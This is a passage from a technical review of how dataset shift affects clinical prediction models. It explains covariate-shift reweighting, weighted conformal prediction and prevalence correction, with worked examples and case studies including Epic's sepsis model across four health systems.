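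Identifying the type from unlabelled data therefore requires assumptions about which shifts could have occurred. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) assume that a shift in medical images is a prevalence shift, a covariate shift or both. They compare incoming images with a reference set from the model's validation data. The comparison uses the distribution of the model's predicted probabilities and general numerical summaries of the images, produced by a separate neural network trained without disease labels.

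Predicted probabilities and image summaries react to different shifts. Predicted probabilities respond to a change in how common the disease is, but they can miss changes unrelated to it. On chest X-rays they revealed fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women, and on 250 mammography exams they revealed only 25% of the changes in scanner. The image summaries, except those from an untrained network, revealed at least 80% of the scanner changes but did worse on changes in prevalence. The procedure of Roschewitz and colleagues combines the two.

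1. Test whether either the predicted probabilities or the image summaries differ between the new images and the reference set. If neither does, report no shift.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the predicted probabilities, and resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
3. Compare the image summaries again. If the difference has disappeared, report prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, covariate shift is present. Report a mixture if the predicted probabilities differed before the resampling and no longer do, and covariate shift alone otherwise.

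The procedure correctly identified prevalence shift in an average of 95% of trials with 1,000 new images and 85% with 500. It correctly identified changes of scanner or site in an average of 89% of trials with 500 images (or 250 mammography exams). Mixtures of shifts were harder to identify. Accuracy on them averaged 85% at the largest sample sizes and ranged from 75% for one chest X-ray collection to 100% for retinal photographs.

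These figures come from shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues created by resampling existing datasets, for example by drawing more images from one scanner or more patients with pneumonia. The true type was therefore always one of the three on offer. The estimate of prevalence in step 2 also assumes that P(X|Y) has stayed the same, which is not true when the scanner has changed as well. A new scanner that makes every lung look slightly denser could raise the predicted probabilities just as more pneumonia would. (The formal definition of prevalence shift in the paper also requires P(X) to stay the same. This cannot be meant literally, because the method detects prevalence shift by its effect on predictions made from X.)

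The procedure has no category for a change in P(Y|X), whether from a new treatment or a new rule for recording the outcome. If P(X) stays the same, such a change cannot be detected from unlabelled images, and the correct answer to step 1 is "no shift". If P(X) changes too, the procedure will report one of its three types and miss the change in P(Y|X). In the two-age example, the new hospital could see from records without outcomes that half the patients are older, and predict an error of 12.5%. It could detect the remaining 4.5 points only after recording who had the outcome.

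## Changes in the mix of patients and guarantees by reweighting

A hospital that has its patients' features but not yet their outcomes can estimate how a new mix of patients will change a model's error. The usual method is importance weighting, or reweighting, which gives each development patient a weight so that the weighted group has the same mix of features as the new hospital's patients. The model's average error over the weighted group estimates its error at the new hospital. Under covariate shift this estimate is unbiased, and developers can use it to certify the model for a hospital before the hospital has recorded any outcomes.

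### The error of a reweighted group

Let p₀(x) again be the share of development patients with features x, and p₁(x) the share at the new hospital. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so patients with features x have the same error rate, e(x), in both places. The error at the new hospital is therefore

Σ p₁(x) e(x) = Σ p₀(x) × [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over development patients in which each patient's error counts w(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) times:

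deployment error = development average of w(X) × loss

The derivation holds for any model and any loss computed separately for each patient, such as a wrong classification or the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome.

In the two-age example, younger patients make up 80% of the development data and 50% of patients at the new hospital, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Older patients make up 20% and 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20%, which is again 12.5%.

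Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but one patient's weighted loss can now reach 2.5 instead of 1, so the margin is 2.5 times as wide. With 10,000 held-out patients and 95% confidence, the margin grows from 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and the certified limit is 15.6%.

The actual error at the new hospital was 17%, above the limit, because the certificate does not cover the 4.5 points due to the change in P(Y|X). More development data would only lower the limit, to 12.8% with a million held-out patients.

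Covariate shift also changes measures that clinicians often treat as fixed properties of a test. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that the true-positive and false-positive rates, like the AUROC, are averages over the patient mix, so they can differ between populations even when P(Y|X) is stable. In the earlier example, 10% of patients over 65 die and 2% of younger patients do. Suppose a rule flags everyone over 65. If 30% of patients are over 65, the rule flags 68% of those who die and 28% of those who survive. If 60% are over 65, it flags 88% of those who die and 58% of those who survive. Reweighting corrects these rates too, if one applies the weights to the patients in both the numerator and the denominator.

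Van Amsterdam notes that average calibration can also change with the mix of patients, for example if a model underestimates risk only in older patients.

### Estimating the weights

With dozens of features, the weights have to come from a classifier that predicts which hospital a patient belongs to, as in DISDE. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the formula. The odds that a patient with features x comes from the new hospital are

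odds(x) = (new patients / development patients) × w(x)

Suppose the classifier is trained on 10,000 development patients and 2,000 from the new hospital. The older patients include 2,000 from development and 1,000 from the new hospital, so their odds of being from the new hospital are 0.5. The younger patients include 8,000 and 1,000, so their odds are 0.125. Multiplying both odds by five, because the development sample is five times as large, again gives weights of 2.5 and 0.625.

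Small samples can give very poor weights. Zhang and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees as the classifier to estimate weights in a simulation where they could calculate the true ones. The mean squared error of the weights for P(X) was about 13 with 100 records, 0.4 with 1,000 and less than 0.1 with 10,000. Since true weights average 1, the estimates from 100 records were close to useless.

Even with exact weights, reweighting needs two assumptions. The first is that P(Y|X) is unchanged, which nobody can check before the new hospital has outcomes. The second is overlap, meaning that every kind of patient at the new hospital also occurs in the development data, because no weight can represent patients who are missing from those data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) warns of the same problem when weighting in the opposite direction, to make an external dataset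 resemble the development data. If the external data lack part of the development population, weighting cannot recover it and the performance estimates may stay biased.

Features alone are enough to look for gaps in overlap, since a good classifier will give patients with no counterpart in the development data a probability near 1 of coming from the new hospital. Recording more about each patient, such as the severity of illness and earlier treatment, makes it more plausible that patients with the same features have the same risk, but less likely that each new patient has a match in the development data.

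### Effective sample size

Uneven weights reduce precision because a few patients account for much of the average. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, 8,000 weights of 0.625 and 2,000 of 2.5 add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to 15,625. The effective sample size is 10,000²/15,625, or 6,400. If only 1% of the 10,000 development patients had been older, each older patient would have needed a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would have been below 400. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality would have been about 61 percentage points.

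The average squared weight, 1.5625 in the example, equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the errors of weighted estimates of this kind shrink at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n, if and only if this average is finite. The largest weight does not affect the rate.

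The figure of 6,400 is only approximate, because precision also depends on which patients have the large weights. In the example these are the older patients, whose errors vary more, so the estimate of 12.5% is about as precise as one from 4,900 unweighted patients.

### Weighted conformal prediction

A doctor cannot judge from a limit on average error how far to trust the prediction for a particular patient. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a range or set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. For example, the developers of a finished model that predicts length of stay can compute the size of its error for each patient in a separate calibration sample and find the threshold that about 90% of these errors do not exceed. For a new patient, they report the predicted stay plus or minus this threshold. If the new patient comes from the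 same population as the calibration sample, the range contains the true length of stay at least 90% of the time, even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

Covariate shift breaks this guarantee. Suppose a range of plus or minus three days covers 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. It then covers 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of patients in the development mix, but only 82.5% in the new mix.

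Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration patient's error by w(x) for that patient's features. They assign the new patient's weight to an error of infinity, because that patient's error is still unknown. The threshold is the smallest value for which the errors at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. If the weights are exact and P(Y|X) has not changed, the range contains the true outcome with probability at least 90% at the new hospital. A new patient who resembles almost nobody in the calibration sample can have more than 10% of the total weight, and the range is then useless because it meets the guarantee by including every possible outcome.

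Their test used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, resampled to create a covariate shift of known form. Over 5,000 random splits with a coverage target of 90%, ordinary conformal ranges covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average. Weighted ranges covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or a random forest. Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting because the effective sample size was smaller. Hospital records would be a harder test, since these data had only five features and the true weights had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

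The 90% is an average over both new patients and possible calibration samples. A range could therefore cover 99% of younger patients and 81% of older ones and still meet the target. A hospital also has only one calibration sample, and the threshold from that sample may cover too few patients. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not specify how often this happens. This makes the guarantee weaker than a certificate as defined earlier, which holds with a stated probability for the sample that the developers have.

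The difference is small with large samples. In the two-age example with 10,000 calibration patients, coverage has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point according to Pournaderi's formulas, so aiming for 90.8% would give at least 90% coverage with roughly 95% confidence.

Errors in the weights can cost more. Lei and Candès, in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020), prove that with estimated weights ŵ the coverage is at least

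1 − α − ½ × development average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)|

where 1 − α is the target. Suppose that a hospital wrongly believes that 40% of its patients are older, when half are. Its weights are then 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.625 and 2.5, the average difference is 0.2, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%. That is the worst case. If the range covers 20 percentage points fewer older patients than younger ones, the actual loss is 2 points. But a hospital that does not know its true weights cannot calculate the average difference either, so the bound does not give it a number to certify. Lei and Candès also show that, in large samples and under further conditions, coverage approaches the target if either the weights or the model's estimates of the spread of outcomes are accurate.

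Very large weights are the hardest to estimate. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, describe how a small region that is common in the new data but rare in the old can distort the threshold, because only a handful of patients determine it. They cap the weights while estimating them and aim for slightly higher coverage. Suppose a rare condition affects 0.1% of development patients and 2% of new ones, which gives a weight of 20. True weights always average 1. With a cap of 5 they average 0.985, so the cap has removed 1.5% of the new population, and raising the coverage target by about 1.5 points makes up for it. Wang and Goel prove a guarantee that holds with a stated probability for a single dataset and allows for learned weights, but it still assumes covariate shift.

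### Intensive care and pathology

Zhang and colleagues applied their Shapley method to a model that predicts death in intensive care and was moved from the American Midwest to the South. They took data from the four largest hospitals in each region in eICU, a public database of about 200,000 admissions at 208 hospitals. They used only 250 Southern records to imitate a hospital with little data. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to the change in patients' ages.

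Much of that change was artificial, because Zhang and colleagues subsampled the Midwestern training data so that patients under 63 were five times as likely to be kept as older ones. They did this because earlier work had found only small losses between these regions. The result shows that the method can detect a deliberately introduced shift, but it is poor evidence about how much age matters between real regions. The 29.5% is also not the total share due to covariate shift, because a change in vital signs or blood results at a given age is also a change in P(X).

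Adding data on older Midwestern patients and retraining the model improved its Brier score in the South by 10.8% and shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern records, alone or combined with the original data, but in effect it mostly reversed the thinning.

Their other case used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each hospital, tested it on the other four, and estimated how much of each loss of accuracy came from a change in P(X) and how much from a change in P(Y|X). They attributed most of the loss to P(X). This agrees with earlier findings that methods which learn from unlabelled images from the new hospital improve performance on this dataset.

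The attribution is plausible, since pathologists everywhere recognise the same tissue as tumour and the hospitals' images differ in appearance. But reweighting may not recover the loss. If a classifier can nearly always tell two hospitals' images apart, the images overlap little, and almost no development image has a useful weight. The comparison of P(Y|X) then also rests on very few images. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest altering the training images, or training a network to produce similar features across hospitals. Castro and colleagues would probably classify part of this loss as acquisition shift, for which reweighting the development images is the wrong remedy.

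### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off the alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, allowing at most one alert per patient per day. It compared the three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after it.

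| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues think that this can explain the higher share. But losing patients could not have increased the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the usual kinds of patients.

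An alert depends only on a patient's features, so a jump in the alert rate of an unchanged model shows that P(X) changed. Covariate shift also requires P(Y|X) to stay the same, and there is good reason to doubt that it did, because fever and rapid breathing, which had often meant bacterial sepsis, often meant Covid-19 in April 2020. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their counts do not show whether the extra alerts were correct or what happened to the PPV.

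Reweighting assumes overlap and an unchanged P(Y|X), and a new disease can violate either assumption, depending on which features the hospital records. If a positive Covid-19 test is one of the features, no development patient has it and overlap fails. If it is not, the new patients may resemble development patients in their recorded features, and the weights will seem reasonable even though P(Y|X) has changed.

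### Reweighting while building a model

Developers can also use the weights when they fit the model. A correct model of P(Y|X) fitted to unlimited data would need no weights, because the patient mix does not affect the risk for patients with given features. With limited data, weighting makes the model most accurate for the kinds of patients it will be used on.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, tested reweighting on 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. They split the patients by age into a source set and a target set, with the target set representing the patients the model would serve. Target patients had a weight of 1. Each source patient's weight came from a logistic regression that predicted which set a patient belonged to, and was capped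 at 1 so that the weighted sample could not be larger than the real one. The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

In one test the source patients were aged 18 to 80 and the target patients 57 to 103. With 20,000 target patients, fewer than the 33,123 that a standard formula required, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, closer to 1 than the other models. With 73,660 target patients, a model fitted to them alone had a slightly better slope than the weighted model, 0.95 against 0.92. In both cases a model fitted to all the data without weights had the highest AUROC, so weighting helped only with calibration.

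In another test, the source patients were all over 75 and the target patients were all 75 or younger. With no overlap, the source patients' weights fell to practically zero, and the weighted model was the same as one fitted to the target patients alone. Both had a slope of 0.77 with 20,000 target patients and 0.94 with 67,678.

Elayan and colleagues recommend using the weights routinely because they did no harm in tests without a shift. But the differences rest on few events, since 20,000 patients include about 42 cardiac arrests at the overall rate. The shifts were also artificial, and the evaluation was internal. Comparisons across many datasets suggest that reweighting usually recovers little of the lost performance.

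### When doctors decide whose outcome is recorded

The calculations so far assume that the development data contain every patient's outcome, but many outcomes are recorded only if a doctor orders a test. Ulichney and Coston (2026) extend reweighting to this case in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. For each patient with a recorded outcome, they divide the usual weight w(x) by the probability that a development patient with the same features would be tested.

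Suppose the development hospital in the two-age example tested all its older patients and half of its younger ones. Weights for the age mix alone would give an estimated error of 15%, because the untested younger patients are missing from the average. Counting each tested younger patient twice brings the estimate back to 12.5%. Ulichney and Coston combine such weights with a second model that predicts the loss from the features, so that small errors in the weights or the model have less effect on the estimate.

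The method needs four assumptions. P(Y|X) must be the same at both hospitals, their patients must overlap enough, and every kind of development patient must have some chance of being tested. The decision to test must also be unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same features. Ulichney and Coston say that neither this last assumption nor the one about P(Y|X) can be tested directly with the data.

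They evaluated the method on eICU hospitals, moving from one with an average mix of patients to three with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that the true error was known, and their estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its total error was among the lowest, though correcting for patient mix alone did about as well at one hospital, and correcting for testing alone did about as well at another.

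They also used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. At two of the hospitals, they estimated a much higher error in predicting raised BNP, a marker of heart failure, than the error in the original data. This estimate can't be checked against true values, because the untested patients have no result. The assumption about testing is also doubtful here. The features covered demographics, admission details and the type of unit, but a doctor who orders a troponin test has often heard about chest pain, which these features don't include.

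In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston broke the assumptions one at a time. Their estimator stayed fairly accurate when some patients had little chance of being tested and when overlap was poor. When an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcome, or when P(Y|X) differed between the hospitals, every estimator they tried became more biased as the violation grew.

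## Changes in how common the outcome is and guarantees by prevalence correction

When only the frequency of the outcome changes, a hospital can correct all of a model's predictions with a single number. Reweighting for a new mix of patients requires a weight for every combination of features. Under prevalence shift, the weight depends only on the outcome, so a sepsis model needs just two, one for patients with sepsis and one for patients without it. This correction requires P(X|Y) to stay the same in both groups.

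### Correcting the predicted odds

Let π₀ be the prevalence in the development data and π₁ the prevalence at the new hospital. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of the outcome for a development patient with features x:

old odds = π₀/(1 − π₀) × P(x | outcome)/P(x | no outcome)

Under prevalence shift, the ratio of the two probabilities of x is the same at the new hospital. Only the prevalence term changes, so

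new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Suppose the prevalence falls from 7.1% to 2.2%. The prevalence odds then fall from 0.0764 to 0.0225, so the correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.294. A predicted risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, becomes odds of 0.0736, a risk of about 6.9%. A predicted risk of 80% becomes 54%.

Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. A hospital can therefore move the threshold instead of correcting the predictions. In this example, a hospital that wants to act at a true risk of 20% should act when the uncorrected prediction reaches 46%.

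Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) give the same correction for any number of outcomes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The correction multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome by the ratio of the outcome's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. One of their examples is the case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of patients with and without a disease. A model built on such data predicts risk as if half of all patients had the disease. If the real prevalence is 20%, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of 20%.

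### Estimating the new prevalence without outcomes

A hospital may know its prevalence from medical records or epidemiological surveys. If it does not, it can estimate the figure from the model's predictions for its own patients. Take again the finding that occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. In the development data 20% of patients have the disease, and the model flags everyone with the finding. At the new hospital the model flags 13.5% of patients. If the new prevalence is π₁, that share must equal 0.8π₁ + 0.1(1 − π₁), which gives a prevalence of 5%. In general,

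new prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

where sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without it whom the model flags. With more than two outcomes, the formula becomes a set of linear equations. One solves them by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns patients with each true outcome to each predicted one.

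This method was already standard when Saerens and colleagues wrote, and a version appeared in epidemiology in 1966. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) supplied the theory for modern models in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They prove that the estimate approaches the true prevalence as the numbers of development patients and new patients grow, even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, it is invertible whenever sensitivity differs from the false-positive rate. The smaller the difference, the noisier the estimate. In the example the difference is 0.7, so an error of 1 percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. With a difference of 0.1, the same error would change it by 10 points.

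A model for a rare disease may never predict a risk above 50%, so a confusion matrix that counts only the most likely outcome would have an empty row. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" confusion matrix that uses average predicted probabilities instead of counts, which can work even if no patient's predicted risk exceeds 50%.

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative based on expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some data are missing. Here the missing data are the new patients' outcomes.

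1. Take the development prevalence as the first estimate.
2. Use the odds correction to adjust every new patient's predicted risk to the current estimate.
3. Average the adjusted risks, take the result as the new estimate, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the model predicts a risk of 67% with the finding and 5% without it. EM's prevalence estimate starts at 20%, falls to 13.6%, 10.4% and 8.7%, and settles at 5%, the same answer as before. EM uses the predicted risks themselves, so they must be reasonably accurate for the development population.

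Saerens and colleagues compared both methods on three public medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 patients with each outcome and tested them on data in which 20% of patients had the rarer outcome.

| Dataset | Prevalence by EM | Prevalence by confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by EM | Accuracy, corrected with true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
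| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM gave the better estimate of prevalence on two of the three datasets, and correcting with even rough estimates recovered most of the available accuracy. But Saerens and colleagues created the shift by leaving out patients from one group, which keeps P(X|Y) the same by design. They also found that correcting when the prevalence had not changed could slightly reduce accuracy, so they recommend testing for a change first.

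Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption without outcomes by matching the development data to the estimated prevalence and seeing whether the features still differ, as in the comparison already described for medical images. This check is useful only with detailed features. With a single yes-or-no finding, if between 10% and 80% of patients have it, some prevalence fits that share exactly.

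### Guarantees at a new prevalence

A certificate under prevalence shift can start from two ordinary held-out certificates, one for patients with the outcome and one for patients without it. Suppose a model flags 60% of 1,000 held-out patients with sepsis and 10% of 9,000 without it. Hoeffding's inequality, with the 5% chance of error divided equally between the groups, gives a sensitivity of at least 55.7% and a false-positive rate of at most 11.4%. The positive predictive value at a prevalence π₁ is

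PPV = π₁ × sensitivity / [π₁ × sensitivity + (1 − π₁) × false-positive rate]

At a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the estimated PPV is 10.9% and the certified minimum is 9.0%. Data from the same held-out patients also give a minimum PPV at any other prevalence and a limit on the overall error rate. If the hospital has to estimate its prevalence, the guarantee must also allow for error in that estimate.

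*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) provides two kinds of guarantee for conformal prediction. A conformal method for sepsis reports a set of possible outcomes for each patient, which can contain "sepsis", "no sepsis", both or, in some versions, neither. Suppose these sets contain the true outcome for 60% of patients with sepsis and 92% of patients without it. They then contain the true outcome for 90.4% of all patients when the prevalence is 5%, but only 85.6% when it is 20%.

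To repair this, Podkopaev and Ramdas weight each calibration patient by the ratio of the new to the old frequency of that patient's recorded outcome. The new patient's outcome is unknown, so the method tries each possible outcome, weights the new patient accordingly, and calculates a separate threshold. If the weights are exact and P(X|Y) has not changed, the prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 90%. For estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage is at least 90% in the limit as the samples used to estimate the weights grow.

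Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a method that needs no weights. It calculates the threshold for "sepsis" only from calibration patients who had sepsis, and the threshold for "no sepsis" only from those who did not. Coverage is then at least 90% within each group, and therefore in any mixture of the two. This holds for finite samples, and the hospital does not have to know its prevalence. However, the sets are larger, because the method must also cover 90% of whichever group the model handles badly. If the model separates the groups poorly, the sets will often contain both outcomes, which does not help a doctor. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that with only two outcomes, calibrated risks may be more useful than sets.

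For their guarantee on calibrated risks, they group patients with similar predictions and apply the odds correction to the observed frequency in each group. If the weights are exact, the error after correction is at most 2κ times the error before it, where κ is the larger weight divided by the smaller. When prevalence falls from 7.1% to 2.2%, the weights are 0.31 and 1.05, so κ is 3.4. If the developers know a group's frequency to within 1 percentage point, the error at the new hospital is guaranteed to be at most about 7 points. This is a worst case, and for a group with a risk of 20%, the correction reduces a 1-point error to 0.4 points.

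### What the correction repairs

Van Amsterdam's rule for AUROC and calibration extends to other measures. Sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag) stay the same under prevalence shift, as AUROC does. PPV and calibration change by amounts one can calculate in advance. A hospital that has recorded some outcomes can therefore test for pure prevalence shift by checking whether sensitivity, specificity and AUROC match their development values within sampling error.

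The most systematic evidence on the correction comes from medical imaging. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, 2023) trained neural networks for 30 classification tasks, using images that included X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy and microscope images. They compared the networks' performance on test sets with equal numbers of images in each class and on test sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

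Calibration worsened as the class frequencies moved apart. The most popular recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number. This can make all the predictions less extreme, but it cannot lower the predicted probability of one disease in every case. Godau and colleagues also added a constant for each class, which serves as the odds correction, and weighted the fit to match the new prevalence. Calibration error then stayed close to zero over the whole range. The correction also reduced the networks' error rate by an average of 25%. Thresholds tuned on the development images did not carry over to the new frequencies.

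The correction does not make a published accuracy figure apply elsewhere, because accuracy depends on prevalence. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy differed from its development value by up to 18 percentage points without recalibration and up to 41 with it. AUROC remained reliable, and so did expected cost when Godau and colleagues calculated it with the new prevalence. Their method needs an estimate of that prevalence but no labelled images from the new hospital, and it tolerated small errors in the estimate. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a later study of 30 tasks, found that the prevalence can be estimated reliably from the data.

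Few developers seem to use such corrections. Among 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration. They produced the shifts by resampling, as Saerens and colleagues did, so their results show how well the correction works when P(X|Y) is the same, but not how often it is the same at two real hospitals.

### Epic's sepsis model in four health systems

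*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) in four US health systems. Version 1 is a logistic regression from 2018 that had already done poorly in a 2021 validation at Michigan. Version 2, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and each health system tuned it on its own past patients before use. According to Epic, organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025.

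The table shows version 2 at the threshold that flags 60% of septic patients in each system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence, all patients | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis incidence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
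| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

If prevalence were the only difference, PPV would be lowest where sepsis was rarest. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, and MetroHealth's incidence of 1.8% after exclusions, PPV would be

0.018 × 0.60 / (0.018 × 0.60 + 0.982 × 0.17) = 6%

MetroHealth's actual PPV was 20%. Its false-positive rate was 4%, against 17% at Michigan, and this more than made up for the lower incidence.

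The thresholds do not fit a prevalence shift either. Adjusting a good model for a lower prevalence should lower its scores. If the scores were calibrated percentages, Michigan's threshold of 14 would correspond to between 6 and 7 at MetroHealth, but MetroHealth's actual threshold was 35.

Tuning complicates this test because the four systems were in effect using four different models. Perfect tuning to a pure prevalence shift would amount to the odds correction and leave the AUROC unchanged, so a range of 0.82 to 0.92 is still evidence against pure prevalence shift. But some systems may have had better tuning data than others. Version 1 is a cleaner test, since the study reports no such tuning for it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, with confidence intervals of about ±0.01. Under pure prevalence shift, a fixed model would have had about the same AUROC everywhere,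 so P(X|Y) must have differed.

All four systems used the same written definition of sepsis, but their patients differed considerably. Michigan and Oregon contributed only tertiary hospitals, which take complicated cases, and fewer of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues think that sepsis acquired outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay. Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor, so differences in prescribing could have changed its features among septic patients.

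Length of stay also differed among patients without sepsis, with a median of 0.7 days at Michigan and 1.0 at Oregon but 0.2 at Emory and MetroHealth. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes, and the main analysis counts a patient as flagged if any score before sepsis begins passes the threshold, so patients who stay longer have more chances of a false alarm. This probably explains only part of the gap, since the AUROC for individual predictions of sepsis within four hours still ranged from 0.75 to 0.86.

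The study also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour of care without a blood count, because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour without one. This removed 30% of septic patients at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth and 10% at Emory. MetroHealth still had the highest AUROC, so the exclusion alone does not explain the ranking. Four health systems are too few to separate the explanations statistically.

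Wong, Currey and colleagues mention baseline sepsis rates among the factors that affect performance. A higher rate cannot by itself lower the AUROC. It more likely indicates that a hospital has complicated patients, who are harder to rank by risk.

### When the cases change along with the prevalence

Lasko and colleagues point out that the prevalence of a disease differs between sites because the prevalence of its causes differs. If some of those causes are features of the model, the odds correction can do harm. In the earlier example, raising the share of patients over 65 from 30% to 60% raises mortality from 4.4% to 6.8%, but a model that predicts 2% for younger patients and 10% for older ones remains exactly right. Correcting its predictions for the higher mortality would change them to 3% and 15%, an average of about 10% across all patients, when only 6.8% die.

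Estimating the prevalence from the model's predictions makes the mistake much worse. In the development data, 68% of the patients who die are over 65, as are 28% of the survivors. If 60% of new patients are over 65, the confusion-matrix formula gives a mortality of about 80%. That figure is implausible, but smaller changes in age produce errors that are easier to believe. If the share of older patients rises only from 30% to 35%, the formula gives a mortality of 17%, when the true figure is 4.8%. Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when the assumption fails. This advice seems risky for clinical models that mix causes with symptoms.

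A new scanner can cause the same error in the correction. Roschewitz and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested a pneumonia model on chest X-rays. When they raised only the prevalence, from 3% to 20%, the correction estimated the prevalence correctly and restored calibration. When they instead raised one scanner make's share of the images from 40% to 90%, the correction made calibration much worse. When they made both changes at once, the correction failed to restore calibration.

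Even if every feature is a symptom, a disease that becomes more common may also become milder on average. Suppose a model flags 90% of severe cases, 40% of mild cases and 5% of patients without the disease. In the development data, 4% of patients have the disease and half of these cases are severe, so sensitivity is 65%. An epidemic then raises the prevalence to 10%, but only a fifth of the cases are severe, so sensitivity falls to 50%. The model now flags 9.5% of patients, from which the confusion-matrix formula estimates a prevalence of 7.5%. The hospital would expect to miss 26 cases in every 1,000 patients, but it actually misses 50. Monitoring the alarms would not reveal the error, since the expected PPV of 51% is close to the true value of 53%. Even if the hospital knew the correct prevalence, it would expect to miss only 35.

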